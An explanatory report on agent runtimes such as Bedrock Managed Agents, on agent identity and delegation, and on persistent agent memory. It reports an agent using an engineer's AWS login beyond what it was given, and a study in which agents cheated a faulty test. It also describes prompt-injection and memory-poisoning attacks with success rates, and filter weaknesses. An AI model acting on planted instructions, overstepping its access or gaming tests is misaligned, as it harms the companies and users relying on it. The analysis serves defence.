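
On Friday 24 April, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, interviewed Altman and Garman about the finished product, now called Bedrock Managed Agents. Thompson suggested that they were packaging OpenAI's models inside an AWS runtime rather than simply putting the models on AWS, which he didn't think was allowed. Altman agreed. He also confirmed that customers got direct access to the API on Azure and a managed service on Amazon, and said he felt "very good" about this as a way to start.

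Garman told Thompson that the models would run through Bedrock, partly on Trainium and partly on GPUs, and that customers' data would stay within their AWS environment. So the companies intended to run the internal calls on AWS, as OpenAI's reading permitted. They said this in an interview recorded before any published term clearly allowed it, though Altman may already have known that the terms were about to change.

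Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on Monday 27 April. Microsoft set out the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap. OpenAI's products must still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.

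"Stateless" had marked the public boundary of Azure's rights for 59 days. The companies then removed that boundary, and no court has ruled on whether the model calls inside a runtime count as stateless API calls. Anyone who uses the word in another contract or in a regulation will have to decide whether it covers those calls.

Thompson argues that Microsoft retreated because exclusivity helped Azure but hurt Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Many large companies wanted to use models on the cloud they already had, which gave Anthropic an advantage. As a major shareholder, Microsoft would lose if OpenAI lost those customers. Directions on Microsoft explains the change more simply: OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google, and the amendment gave them Microsoft's formal approval. Thompson's account better explains why Microsoft gave up a right it had been defending in March, although it is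 an outsider's interpretation of Microsoft's motives.

### What reached Bedrock, and when

The next day, AWS and OpenAI launched three offerings in limited preview, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents come to AWS* (2026). One of them, Managed Agents, was evidently the Stateful Runtime Environment under a new name. Altman had still called it the "SRE" in the interview, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes a jointly developed service that combines OpenAI's models, the Codex harness and AgentCore.

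The launch of the models themselves was more striking. In *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), AWS told customers that they could use OpenAI's frontier models through Bedrock "for the first time". They would use Bedrock's ordinary APIs, without a managed agent. Two days earlier, under the published terms, only Azure could host this product.

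| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's models on Bedrock | The joint runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Not offered | Announced, with launch expected within a few months |
| 28 April | Limited preview | Limited preview, as Bedrock Managed Agents |
| June | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 roll out, with Codex | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 family generally available | |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra generally available | |
| 29 September | | Public preview reported |
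| 1 December | Available | Still in public preview |

OpenAI's models were running on Amazon Bedrock before September 2026, when some trade reports say they first left Azure. Amazon's dated list of launches (2026) records the preview in April, the wider rollout in June and the general release of three models in July. In *OpenAI and AWS expand partnership at re:Invent* (2026), published on 1 December, OpenAI wrote that its models had been running on Bedrock for "less than 6 months", which puts the start in June. OpenAI was presumably counting from the wider rollout, since the limited preview had begun seven months before the post. The September date may come from the release of GPT-6 Astra or from the public preview of Managed Agents.

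If "left Azure" refers to where OpenAI runs its own services, even June is too late a date. Directions on Microsoft notes that OpenAI had arranged in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. Running services on another cloud is different from letting that cloud sell access to the models, which Azure alone could do until April.

### The runtime without its legal purpose

The companies' actions after 27 April support their claim that they wanted the runtime for its own sake. They could have dropped it that day if it had only been a way around Azure's exclusivity, but they launched it the next day and kept working on it. In September, Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, described an "ongoing engineering project" with OpenAI to build a harness for fully managed agents, and predicted that agents would eventually run for years (Haranas (2026), *AWS, OpenAI Building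 AI Agents That Run For Years With 'Elastic Pricing'*).

There is less evidence that customers wanted the runtime. Thompson had suggested to both executives, in what he called a cynical view, that AWS's customers simply wanted OpenAI's models and this product was a way to supply them. Both agreed that customers wanted the models, but Altman hoped that within a year people would talk more about the new product than about getting the models through AWS. Seven months later, the models were generally available but the runtime was not. In its December announcement, OpenAI said that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, but of Managed Agents it said only that the preview was open.

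The partnership around the runtime has also loosened. In April, Altman told Thompson that OpenAI was building this service exclusively with Amazon. When Thompson asked Garman whether AWS would offer something similar for other models, Garman said only that AWS was focused on OpenAI "right now". Since then, OpenAI has opened its own Agents API, and AWS has previewed Anthropic's Managed Agents.

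## Under whose identity does an agent act, and who answers for what it does?

Whichever company hosts the runtime, the invoice agent needs a credential, such as a key, a password or a digital certificate, to log in to the ledger, the mailbox and the bank. The credential determines what the agent may do in each system and whose name appears in the log. An agent can use a key that several programs share, an employee's login, an account of its own, or a delegation that names both the agent and the person it works for.

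### Four ways to pay Brandt

The €14,200 payment to Brandt could go through under any of these arrangements, but each leaves the company with different evidence and a different way to respond to a theft.

| Arrangement | What the bank's log shows | What a stolen credential exposes | How the company withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | "Finance integration" paid Brandt | Everything the key allows, until someone replaces it | Replace the key in every program that uses it |
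| User's own login | The finance manager paid Brandt | Everything she can do with that login | End her sessions and reset her login, which interrupts her own work |
| Agent identity | The invoice agent paid Brandt | Everything the agent can do for anyone it serves | Disable the agent's account |
| Delegation | The invoice agent paid Brandt for the finance manager | What the grant covers, until the token expires | Cancel the grant and leave both accounts in place |

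Companies can end up using a shared credential without choosing to. On AWS, a program runs under a role, which is a set of permissions. According to Teleport, which sells access-control software, AgentCore's tool gateway by default checks that a request is well formed but doesn't pass the user's identity to the tool. Every user's request then reaches the tool under the same role. The company has to give that role more permissions than most users need, or some users can't do their work.

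An agent can also pick up an employee's login by accident. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was using an agent for design work on a company laptop. The agent needed details of the company's AWS environment, found that the engineer was already signed in, and used that login. The story comes from a customer of HYPR, a vendor with a product to promote, but it is plausible. AWS warns that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because a person's judgement normally acts as the safeguard. If the invoice agent used the finance manager's login, its ban on approving payments would exist only in its prompt, and the bank couldn't distinguish its payments from hers.

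Giving the agent its own account separates its actions from the manager's in the log and lets the company revoke the agent's access without revoking the manager's. The new difficulty is that the account needs enough rights for the agent to serve all its users.

### An agent with more rights than the person asking

Suppose the company lets the agent pay invoices below €5,000 without confirmation. A purchasing clerk, who may look up orders but not release payments, tells the agent that a supplier is about to stop deliveries and that its €3,000 invoice has to be paid today. The agent pays it, and the bank accepts the payment because the agent is authorized to make it. The clerk has used the agent to make a payment she had no right to make, without stealing a credential. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A supplier with no account at the company could do the same through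 prompt injection.

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through a similar case, in which the sales and finance departments share one agent. Developers have traditionally given such an agent access to all the data and relied on its code to filter the results for each user. If the filter has a bug or an attacker gets around it, all the data is exposed. AWS instead has the database enforce the limit. The agent's own role can't read the table, so for each request the agent obtains 15-minute credentials that carry the employee's department, and the access rules block any other department's records.

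This is a real improvement, but it has gaps. Access is limited by department, so a stolen credential still exposes everything that department's employees can read in the table. The agent also has to hold the employee's signed ID token to obtain the 15-minute credentials, and an attacker who copied the token could keep requesting new credentials until the token expired. For searches of internal documents, AWS still relies on the agent's code to apply the filter, because AWS's access rules can't check that filter. AWS suggests separate document collections for departments that need stricter isolation.

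### Exchanging one token for another

The credentials in AWS's example start from a token, a short piece of signed data that a program presents instead of a password. A token typically names the user, the issuer, the service that may accept it and the time it expires. OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, lets a person give a program a token without sharing a password. In an example from AWS, a restaurant app emails invitations to a user's friends. To allow this, the user signs in with her email provider and gives the app permission to read her contacts and send messages. The app receives a token that permits only those two actions.

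That procedure needs a person at a browser, which doesn't suit an agent that works overnight. OAuth token exchange, which the internet standards body IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a service accept one token and issue another in its place. AWS uses it to give an agent access to Salesforce, a customer database:

1. The employee signs in, and the company's identity provider issues a token that names her and her department.
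2. The application sends this token to AgentCore with her question. AgentCore checks the signature, issuer, expiry time and department before any of the agent's code runs.
3. AgentCore swaps the token for one that ties her identity to the agent's and works only inside AgentCore.
4. The agent presents the new token and asks for access to Salesforce.
5. AgentCore sends Salesforce the employee's identity, together with a secret that the agent never sees.
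6. Salesforce finds her account and returns a token with her rights.
7. The agent calls Salesforce with that token and gets only the records she could open herself.

The agent can't ask for another employee's token, because AgentCore ties the request to the person who signed in. If the bank supported this exchange, it would check the purchasing clerk's own rights and refuse the payment. Many outside services may not support the exchange, and even Salesforce needs custom code and a matching ID for every user.

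Token expiry may not end an agent's access during a task that lasts for days, because AgentCore Identity, the part of the service that holds these credentials, automatically replaces some expired access tokens. Short lifetimes therefore limit a thief who has copied a token more than they limit the agent. To cut off the agent, the company has to stop the renewals.

RFC 8693 also allows a second token in the exchange, the actor token, which identifies whoever is acting for the user. The returned token can then identify both the user and the actor. AWS's Salesforce example sets the actor token to "None", so the exchange identifies the user whose rights apply and the registered application that is calling, but not the agent. If several agents share that application, a reviewer would also need AgentCore's records to find out which of them opened a customer's file.

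AWS logs have come closer to identifying both the user and the agent. In 2024, AWS began recording a user's ID beside the role when an application passes that ID on. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, used a newer version of this feature to add the agent. A single log entry in his demonstration records the user, the coding agent, the agent's session, the laptop's serial number and the kind of evidence that an agent was involved. A company could also write rules that let an engineer open a file but refuse her agent. Steele built this for agents on laptops, using AI-written code that he hadn't reviewed closely. An agent could evade detection by removing the traces his code looks for. He presents the tool more as a way to reconstruct what happened, such as which agent session deleted some storage, than as a way to block agents.

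### SPIFFE and AWS's identities for agents

An exchange can name the agent only if the agent can prove who it is. If the proof is a stored password, anyone who finds the password can pose as the agent. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, removes the need for a stored password. The platform checks details of the running program, such as its account and environment, against a template. If they match, the platform issues a short-lived signed document that contains the program's name and that other systems can verify.

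The name is only as specific as the template. One example template in SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token* builds the name from the AWS account number and an environment tag. Every program in the same account with the tag "production" would get the same name, so, as with a shared key, the name wouldn't show which program had acted. To identify the invoice agent, the template would have to include something that only that agent has.

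In December 2026, AWS previewed SPIFFE identities for agents and other software as part of Identity and Access Management (IAM), its permissions system. According to the Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), the credentials are either JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which last at most an hour, or X.509 certificates, which last 12 hours by default and which administrators can shorten to as little as one hour. A service that checks the credentials can set its own limit, between 15 minutes and 12 hours. The preview works with AgentCore's runtime and gateway, and with Amazon's service for running containers on Kubernetes.

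A credential stolen at a random moment stays valid, on average, for another half of its lifetime. A one-hour token would work for another 30 minutes and a 12-hour certificate for another six hours, though the thief would also need the certificate's private key. By default, AWS gives certificates the longest lifetime it allows, and a company whose agent pays invoices has good reason to shorten it.

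Agents on AgentCore had identities before the new feature. AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, written during the 2025 preview, describes an identity that an agent keeps across environments and types of login. The new feature puts agents' identities into the permission system that the rest of AWS uses and bases them on an open standard.

Giving an agent a new identity doesn't narrow its permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent running under a broad role keeps that role's permissions, whatever its identity is called. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a case in which researchers showed that credentials taken from one agent could be used to reach every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. An agent's code can also change overnight while its name stays the same, so the change can go unnoticed.

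### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Microsoft focuses more on connecting each agent to a person. Entra, its identity service for companies, has a separate type of account for agents, called an agent identity. Administrators create these accounts from a blueprint, which holds the credentials and settings that many agents share. When an agent needs access, Microsoft uses the blueprint's credentials to request a token for that agent.

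This makes large numbers of agents easier to manage, but it also makes them depend on the same blueprint. Disabling a blueprint disables every agent identity made from it, according to Semperis, an identity security company. That is useful in an emergency, but if 40 departments share a blueprint, disabling it over one misbehaving agent stops the agents in all 40. Anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably request tokens for all of those agents. New agents start with limited permissions, some inherited from the blueprint, and an agent, its owner or its sponsor can request more (Microsoft).

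Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes the owner as the technical administrator and the sponsor as the business owner, accountable for the agent's purpose, lifecycle decisions and access reviews. Owners are optional and can be programs, but Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity.

Not all of Microsoft's logs distinguish agents from other callers yet. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach a company's Microsoft data, record an agent's requests as coming from an application, or from a user if the agent has a user account. Microsoft tells administrators to combine these logs with Entra's sign-in records to find out whether the caller was an agent. An investigator who didn't know to do this could mistake an agent's user account for an employee's.

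### The argument about "uncontrolled delegation"

Brigette Bucke and Marc Cressall, who write for AWS's public sector team, trace three familiar failures of agents to "uncontrolled delegation" (*Controlling delegation in agentic AI with Amazon Bedrock Agent Core*, quoted in *AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw*, 2026). The failures are prompt injection, excessive agency (an agent doing more than it should) and information leaks. A system hands over trust when it accepts input, the power to act when it connects tools, and access when it opens its data. Bucke and Cressall advise asking what the check is at each of these points. If the answer is "the model decides", nobody is controlling the delegation.

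Their example is an agent that summarises vendors' bids. On page 47 of an 80-page bid, one vendor has hidden an instruction to recommend immediate approval. To test for this weakness, they suggest planting such an instruction in the agent's own documents and then asking it an ordinary question. The argument rests on this scenario, and no measurements support it.

Better identity controls wouldn't catch the sentence on page 47, because the employee who asked for the summary is entitled to it, the agent is allowed to read the bids, and every token is valid. The agent gives bad advice without exceeding its permissions. Only checks on the content it reads, or on what it then does, would help.

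*AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw*, published on 8 October by the API directory APIs.io, holds AWS to its own standard. APIs.io rates how well each provider's public interfaces support agents. It says Bedrock's record describes "no way for an agent to act under a delegated, attributable grant". It also found no way to rehearse an action or reverse one.

This goes too far as a criticism of AWS's platform. *AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw* acknowledges that the directory had no page for AgentCore, where AWS put these functions. AWS had published its instructions for token exchange in August. The objection about "attributable" delegation is harder to dismiss, because a developer who copies AWS's Salesforce example gets a delegation that doesn't name the agent.

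The December preview answers only part of the criticism. By 林's account, it identifies the agent but not the person the agent is working for. In its wider announcement, quoted by KBY Technologies, AWS promises that an agent will have "no more access than the person it's working for". A SPIFFE identity can't enforce that promise because it contains no information about the person. A company could combine it with token exchange or with the feature Steele used, but would have to build and test the combination itself. The preview, as reported, also adds no way to rehearse or reverse an action.

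### What researchers have proposed

Researchers had asked for more than this before the products appeared. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an ID linked to information that others could look up before dealing with it. The ID was meant to let investigators find out whom to investigate after an incident, and let anyone facing a malfunctioning system find out whom to contact to shut it down. The paper compares these IDs to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type.

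Identifying the instance rather than the product matters a good deal for a stateful runtime, because "the invoice agent" may have run 30 sessions this year with different instructions and notes in memory. A session ID leads directly to the log that explains the payment. The session number in Steele's log entry does this inside one company. Chan and colleagues wanted outsiders such as Brandt to be able to look up the ID too, but neither AWS's preview nor Entra Agent ID appears to offer that.

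*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang et al., 2025) treats identity as one of several shared systems outside the agent. Some would attribute actions to agents and their users, while others would shape how agents interact or detect and remedy harm. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono et al., 2025) focuses on how a user delegates authority to an agent. It extends OAuth and its companion sign-in standard, OpenID Connect, with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The design would also translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can read. This translation looks like the weakest step, because "pay the usual suppliers" can become several different rules and the user may never see which one the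 system chose.

Standards bodies have moved more slowly than vendors. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry how to secure agents, and AWS responded, according to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents and invited comments on a possible project to apply existing standards to them.

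### Does a name settle who is responsible?

Suppose the agent pays Brandt's disputed invoice because compaction dropped the finance manager's instruction to wait. With every feature described so far, the log would show that the invoice agent made the payment for the finance manager, in a particular session, after an approval from her account. This would be accurate, but the company still wouldn't know whose mistake it was. The manager approved the payment, but the request on her screen may not have mentioned the dispute. The developers could have kept her instruction somewhere compaction wouldn't remove it. The vendor wrote the program that produced the summary that left it out.

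Microsoft compares an Agent ID to the identification number that a factory stamps on a car. The comparison also fits the ID's limits. Investigators can use a car's number to find the registered keeper, who is the right person to ask first, but they can't use it to establish who was driving or whether the brakes had failed.

*Beyond Human Identity* (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says each important action should be traceable to the agent, its owner, the user who delegated the task and the policy that allowed it. Including the policy is valuable because it extends the trail to whoever wrote the rule. The article also describes an agent registered to resolve billing disputes that starts exporting customer records for what appears to be market analysis. Its identity and permissions are valid, but its purpose is wrong. The article suggests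 recording each agent's purpose and checking its actions against it. This is harder than checking a signature, because someone has to decide whether a given export helps resolve a billing dispute.

A company can settle part of the question by appointing someone to answer for the agent, as Microsoft does with sponsors. The sponsor is responsible for the agent's purpose and access, and the company can hold her accountable for these without proving that she caused a particular action, such as a payment. Whether a court or regulator would hold only the sponsor responsible is a separate legal question. Within the company, the appointment is fair only if the sponsor can inspect the agent, limit it and switch it off, because otherwise she takes the blame for decisions that the developers or the vendor made.

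Identity is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. When programs share a key, an investigation may stall at the first step because nobody can show which one paid. Investigators can move past that step if the log has both names, and then examine what the agent read, what the manager saw and who configured the payment tool.

### Chains of agents

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents hand work to other agents. The finance manager asks an assistant to settle the month's invoices, the assistant passes the job to a coordinating agent, and that agent sends the PDFs to one subagent and the payments to another. Mukhija and Gupta write that by the third handover, the original user is invisible unless each system has deliberately passed her identity along.

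The first of two proposed rules is to record the chain of actors, using the part of RFC 8693 that names the acting party. A token can list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one. Under the standard, those earlier names are only informational, so a service has to base its access decision on the user and the current actor. The list helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't limit anyone's rights.

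The second rule does that by requiring each agent to pass on only part of its authority. If the coordinating agent may read invoices and pay up to €20,000, the subagent that handles PDFs should get permission only to read. Text hidden in Brandt's PDF could still mislead that subagent, but the subagent couldn't pay anyone. If the coordinating agent passed on all its rights, the subagent that reads untrusted documents could also move money.

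AWS promised in December to give subagents, as well as agents, separate identities, according to press coverage that KBY Technologies cites. Separate identities don't help much if the subagents share a sandbox and therefore each other's credentials. One subagent could then act under another's identity, and the log would record the wrong subagent.

### Agents that outlast the employee who set them up

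Suppose the finance manager leaves the company while the invoice agent is still scheduled to run every month. If the agent uses her login, it stops when the company closes her account, possibly halfway through a payment run. If it uses a shared key or its own identity, it keeps running, and its approval requests may go to a mailbox nobody reads. If she delegated access to the agent, that access should end when her account is closed, although tokens already issued may work until they expire.

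Mukhija and Gupta cite survey research by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 51% of organisations reported no clear ownership of their AI identities, and 16% didn't track the creation of new AI credentials. It also found that 47% of non-human identities, a category that includes ordinary programs, had gone unchanged for more than a year. Mukhija and Gupta don't say how many respondents there were or how the Alliance chose them. Their reference dates from 2025, before most of the current runtimes went on sale. The figures suggest that many organisations had lost track of who owned their AI identities, but they can't show how common ownerless agents are in December 2026.

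Microsoft has the most explicit answer to this problem. Its automated workflows can update an agent's sponsor or deactivate the agent (Microsoft), and its documentation describes a deletion process that cleans up related objects and lets an administrator restore a deleted identity (Microsoft). Mukhija and Gupta recommend a cruder method for agents already running: list them all, give each an owner and a purpose, and disable any that nobody claims.

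Assigning a new sponsor to an agent is easier than teaching that sponsor how the agent works. The manager's successor can take over the invoice agent by changing one field in Entra. She also takes over instructions she didn't write and whatever the agent has saved in its memory store, including the note about Brandt. If nobody has explained these to her, she will be the sponsor on record for the next wrong payment without knowing how the agent works.

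## What new problems does lasting memory bring?

Suppose the finance manager's successor finds a second note about Brandt in the agent's memory store: "Bank details changed in September, use the new account." Nobody at the company remembers it. The agent may have copied it from a genuine email or a forged PDF, or a summary may have mixed up two suppliers. The company has deleted the session that would show where the note came from. If the note is false, it can affect every payment run until somebody notices it, whereas in a stateless call it would have disappeared when the call ended.

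### How an agent writes and recalls memories

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text gets into an agent's memory. Someone can tell the agent to remember something. The agent can have standing instructions to save whatever looks useful. The system can save a summary of the conversation during compaction or at the end of a session. Some agents also write up a finished task as a procedure for next time. In all but the first case, a model chooses what to keep and how to word it.

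On Managed Agents, the agent recalls its notes by opening the files it needs. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a passage in the system prompt describes each store and where to find it. On AgentCore, according to AWS's *Memory types*, the application saves the raw conversation as events. A separate process extracts facts, preferences and summaries from these events and consolidates them with existing memories. If one conversation shows that Brandt bills in euros and another that its Zurich branch bills in francs, consolidation may produce a single record that leaves out Zurich.

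AgentCore can retrieve these records by semantic search. In a typical system, a model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A common measure of how well a memory m matches a query q is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

sim(m, q) = e(m)·e(q) / (‖e(m)‖ ‖e(q)‖)

The system returns the few memories with the highest scores. For a request to pay Brandt's October invoice, the note about Brandt's bank details would score well. The score depends on subject matter, not on whether the note is true or who supplied it. Some assistants skip the search and put every memory into the prompt, and others use a second model to pick the relevant ones.

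Besides the agent, developers can edit any memory on Managed Agents, through the API or Anthropic's console. On AgentCore, the application can create, change and delete records, and AWS notes that consolidation also deletes duplicate or superseded ones. Brandt has no account on either system, but the agent reads Brandt's PDFs and a model selects what to save from them, so a supplier can influence the memory without permission to edit it.

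### Planted memories

To profit from a false memory, an attacker needs the agent to write it, recall it in a later session and act on it. The chance of success is

P(written) × P(recalled | written) × P(acted on | recalled).

Published success rates often refer to only one of these factors, so a figure near 100% may describe only the writing.

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, requires the attacker to put records directly into the agent's memory and a trigger phrase into later requests. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, argued that attackers often have no such access. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. For example, an attacker can use a series of requests to get the agent to record, as its own reasoning, that one patient's data is now under another patient's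 number. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the second patient instead.

Dong and colleagues tested medical, shopping and question-answering agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant false reasoning in memory succeeded, and 76.8% of later requests about the targets produced the result the attacker wanted. On one set of hospital records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100. On two other datasets, it stayed above 80%. The attack depends on users sharing one memory. If each user had a separate one, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

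Attackers can plant instructions in an agent's memory without having an account if the agent reads their documents. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, demonstrated this in 2025 on an Amazon Bedrock agent. A malicious web page inserted instructions into the agent's summary of the session, which carried them into later sessions.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three steps on six newer models. They built 700 test cases, each pairing a document, such as a news article, legal filing or code, with a false memory about the user. Each document contained a hidden passage meant to make the assistant save the false memory. The researchers then tested a sample of these memories in new conversations, without the document. The table shows results for memories meant to change an agent's actions. The last column covers cases where the later task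 was related to the memory.

| Model | Wrote the false memory | Acted on it after recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much safer than the other models mainly because it rarely saved false memories. Once a false memory was saved, the model acted on it in most related tasks. It was less careful with false memories about preferences and beliefs, saving 64.2% of them. These rates also depend on the setup a model runs in. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

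Across all three steps, the attacks on agents' actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. A false note about Brandt's bank account would therefore do most of its harm when the agent pays Brandt. A company that tested the agent only on other suppliers would probably find nothing wrong. All six models predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may have different rates.

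Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, which let them see the effect of the surrounding software. In 3,240 test cases, OpenClaw saved 34% of the planted memories and HERMES saved 67%. Of the memories each agent saved, 17% changed OpenClaw's behaviour in a later session and 65% changed HERMES's. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it calls a search tool. HERMES's design choices are meant to make it more useful on long jobs, but they also make it easier to poison.

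A memory store that has been in use for a year contains far more than most test stores do. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by placing one malicious instruction in a tool result and following an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna through later sessions, using five open-source memory systems. When the tasks all came from one line of work and the researchers had tuned the instruction to the memory system, the agent carried it out in 9% to 46% of later tasks. The rate was 0% to 5.3% in a harder test for the attacker, in which the tasks came from four lines of work and the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. On every system, this was lower than in the same test without the conversations. Four of the five systems still stored the instruction more than 95% of the time, but more entries competed with it when the agent searched its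 memory.

An attack that succeeds on few tasks can still affect many agents. On Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of runs included at least one later task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Planted instructions also multiplied, because when an agent follows one, the record of that session can be saved to memory with the instruction in it. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so deleting the original note may not remove the instruction.

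Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in links that people had received by email. The links were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This is good evidence that ordinary businesses will try to plant memories, but Microsoft didn't measure how many attempts changed an assistant's memory. It also found that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked.

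### Defending a memory store

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes defences as "an emerging area with limited dedicated work". AWS's *Encrypt your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* compares prompt injection to attacks that slip commands into a database query, where AWS secures the database and the customer has to secure the application. AWS also leaves customers responsible for preventing memory poisoning. That division is less convincing when AgentCore turns a supplier's text into a memory, because AWS runs the extraction process. Customers can check its input and output.

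AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends reviewing everything before it enters memory, including tool results, messages from other agents and the output of consolidation. Software should block clearly harmful text and hold doubtful text for a person to review. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to catch prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. *MemPoison* (2026) describes another attack that survives selective extraction and common filters.

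Even a good filter creates a lot of work for the reviewer. PromptArmor caught 68% of all attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, among 100,000 documents it would catch 68 attacks, miss 32 and hold back 999 harmless documents. The reviewer would see about 15 false alarms for each attack caught. Reading the documents wouldn't always reveal which were attacks. A forged notice that Brandt has changed banks can look exactly like a real one, so somebody would have to phone Brandt to check.

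Another approach is to separate trusted from untrusted text. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside documents in markers and told the model not to form memories from anything inside them. For memories about preferences and beliefs, this cut GPT-5.5's writing rate from 99.8% to 4.6%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell only from 96.2% to 78.8%. A different defence, using automatically refined instructions, cut Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

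Memory permissions hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, because the file system rejects any attempt to write to a read-only store. A Managed Agents session can have up to eight memory stores, so the company could keep suppliers' bank details in one that only staff can edit and let the agent write its notes in another. The agent might still follow a false note in the second store, so the payment tool should take the account number from the company's approved records.

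Dash and colleagues propose recording where each memory came from, so that the system can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources, but they didn't test the idea. AgentCore now has a feature that could support it. Before June 2026, a model inferred the labels on long-term memories. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) announced that applications could attach labels that reach the final record unchanged. AWS presents these labels as a way to organise and filter memories, but a company could also use one to mark text from a supplier. The label would have to follow every copy, because if the agent read a marked note and repeated its content in an unmarked session, the new memory would look like the company's own.

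Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can act and prompt the company to check facts again. They don't help against an attacker who plants the memory just before it's needed, as Dong and colleagues point out. An agent that rewrites an old note may also reset its expiry date. Expiry works better for facts that change and do serious damage when wrong, such as account numbers, than for facts such as Brandt billing in euros.

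### Drift without an attacker

Memories can also become wrong without anyone interfering with them. Suppose each monthly consolidation starts from the previous version and has a 98% chance (an illustrative figure) of preserving a fact correctly. After 12 consolidations, the fact has a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of being intact. Once the reference to Brandt's Zurich branch is gone, later consolidations can't restore it from the note, and if the raw conversations have expired, they can't restore it from anything else in the memory.

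Saved procedures can preserve mistakes too. HERMES refines its procedures as it uses them. According to Dash and colleagues, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated. They worried about attackers planting steps, but the same process would also keep an honest mistake. If the agent once paid an invoice without checking for credit notes and the payment went through, skipping that check could become part of the procedure.

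Anthropic's tool for tidying memory, which it calls dreaming, writes the consolidated notes to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. The company can catch drift more easily if it compares the two stores before switching to the new one.

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another through shared records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

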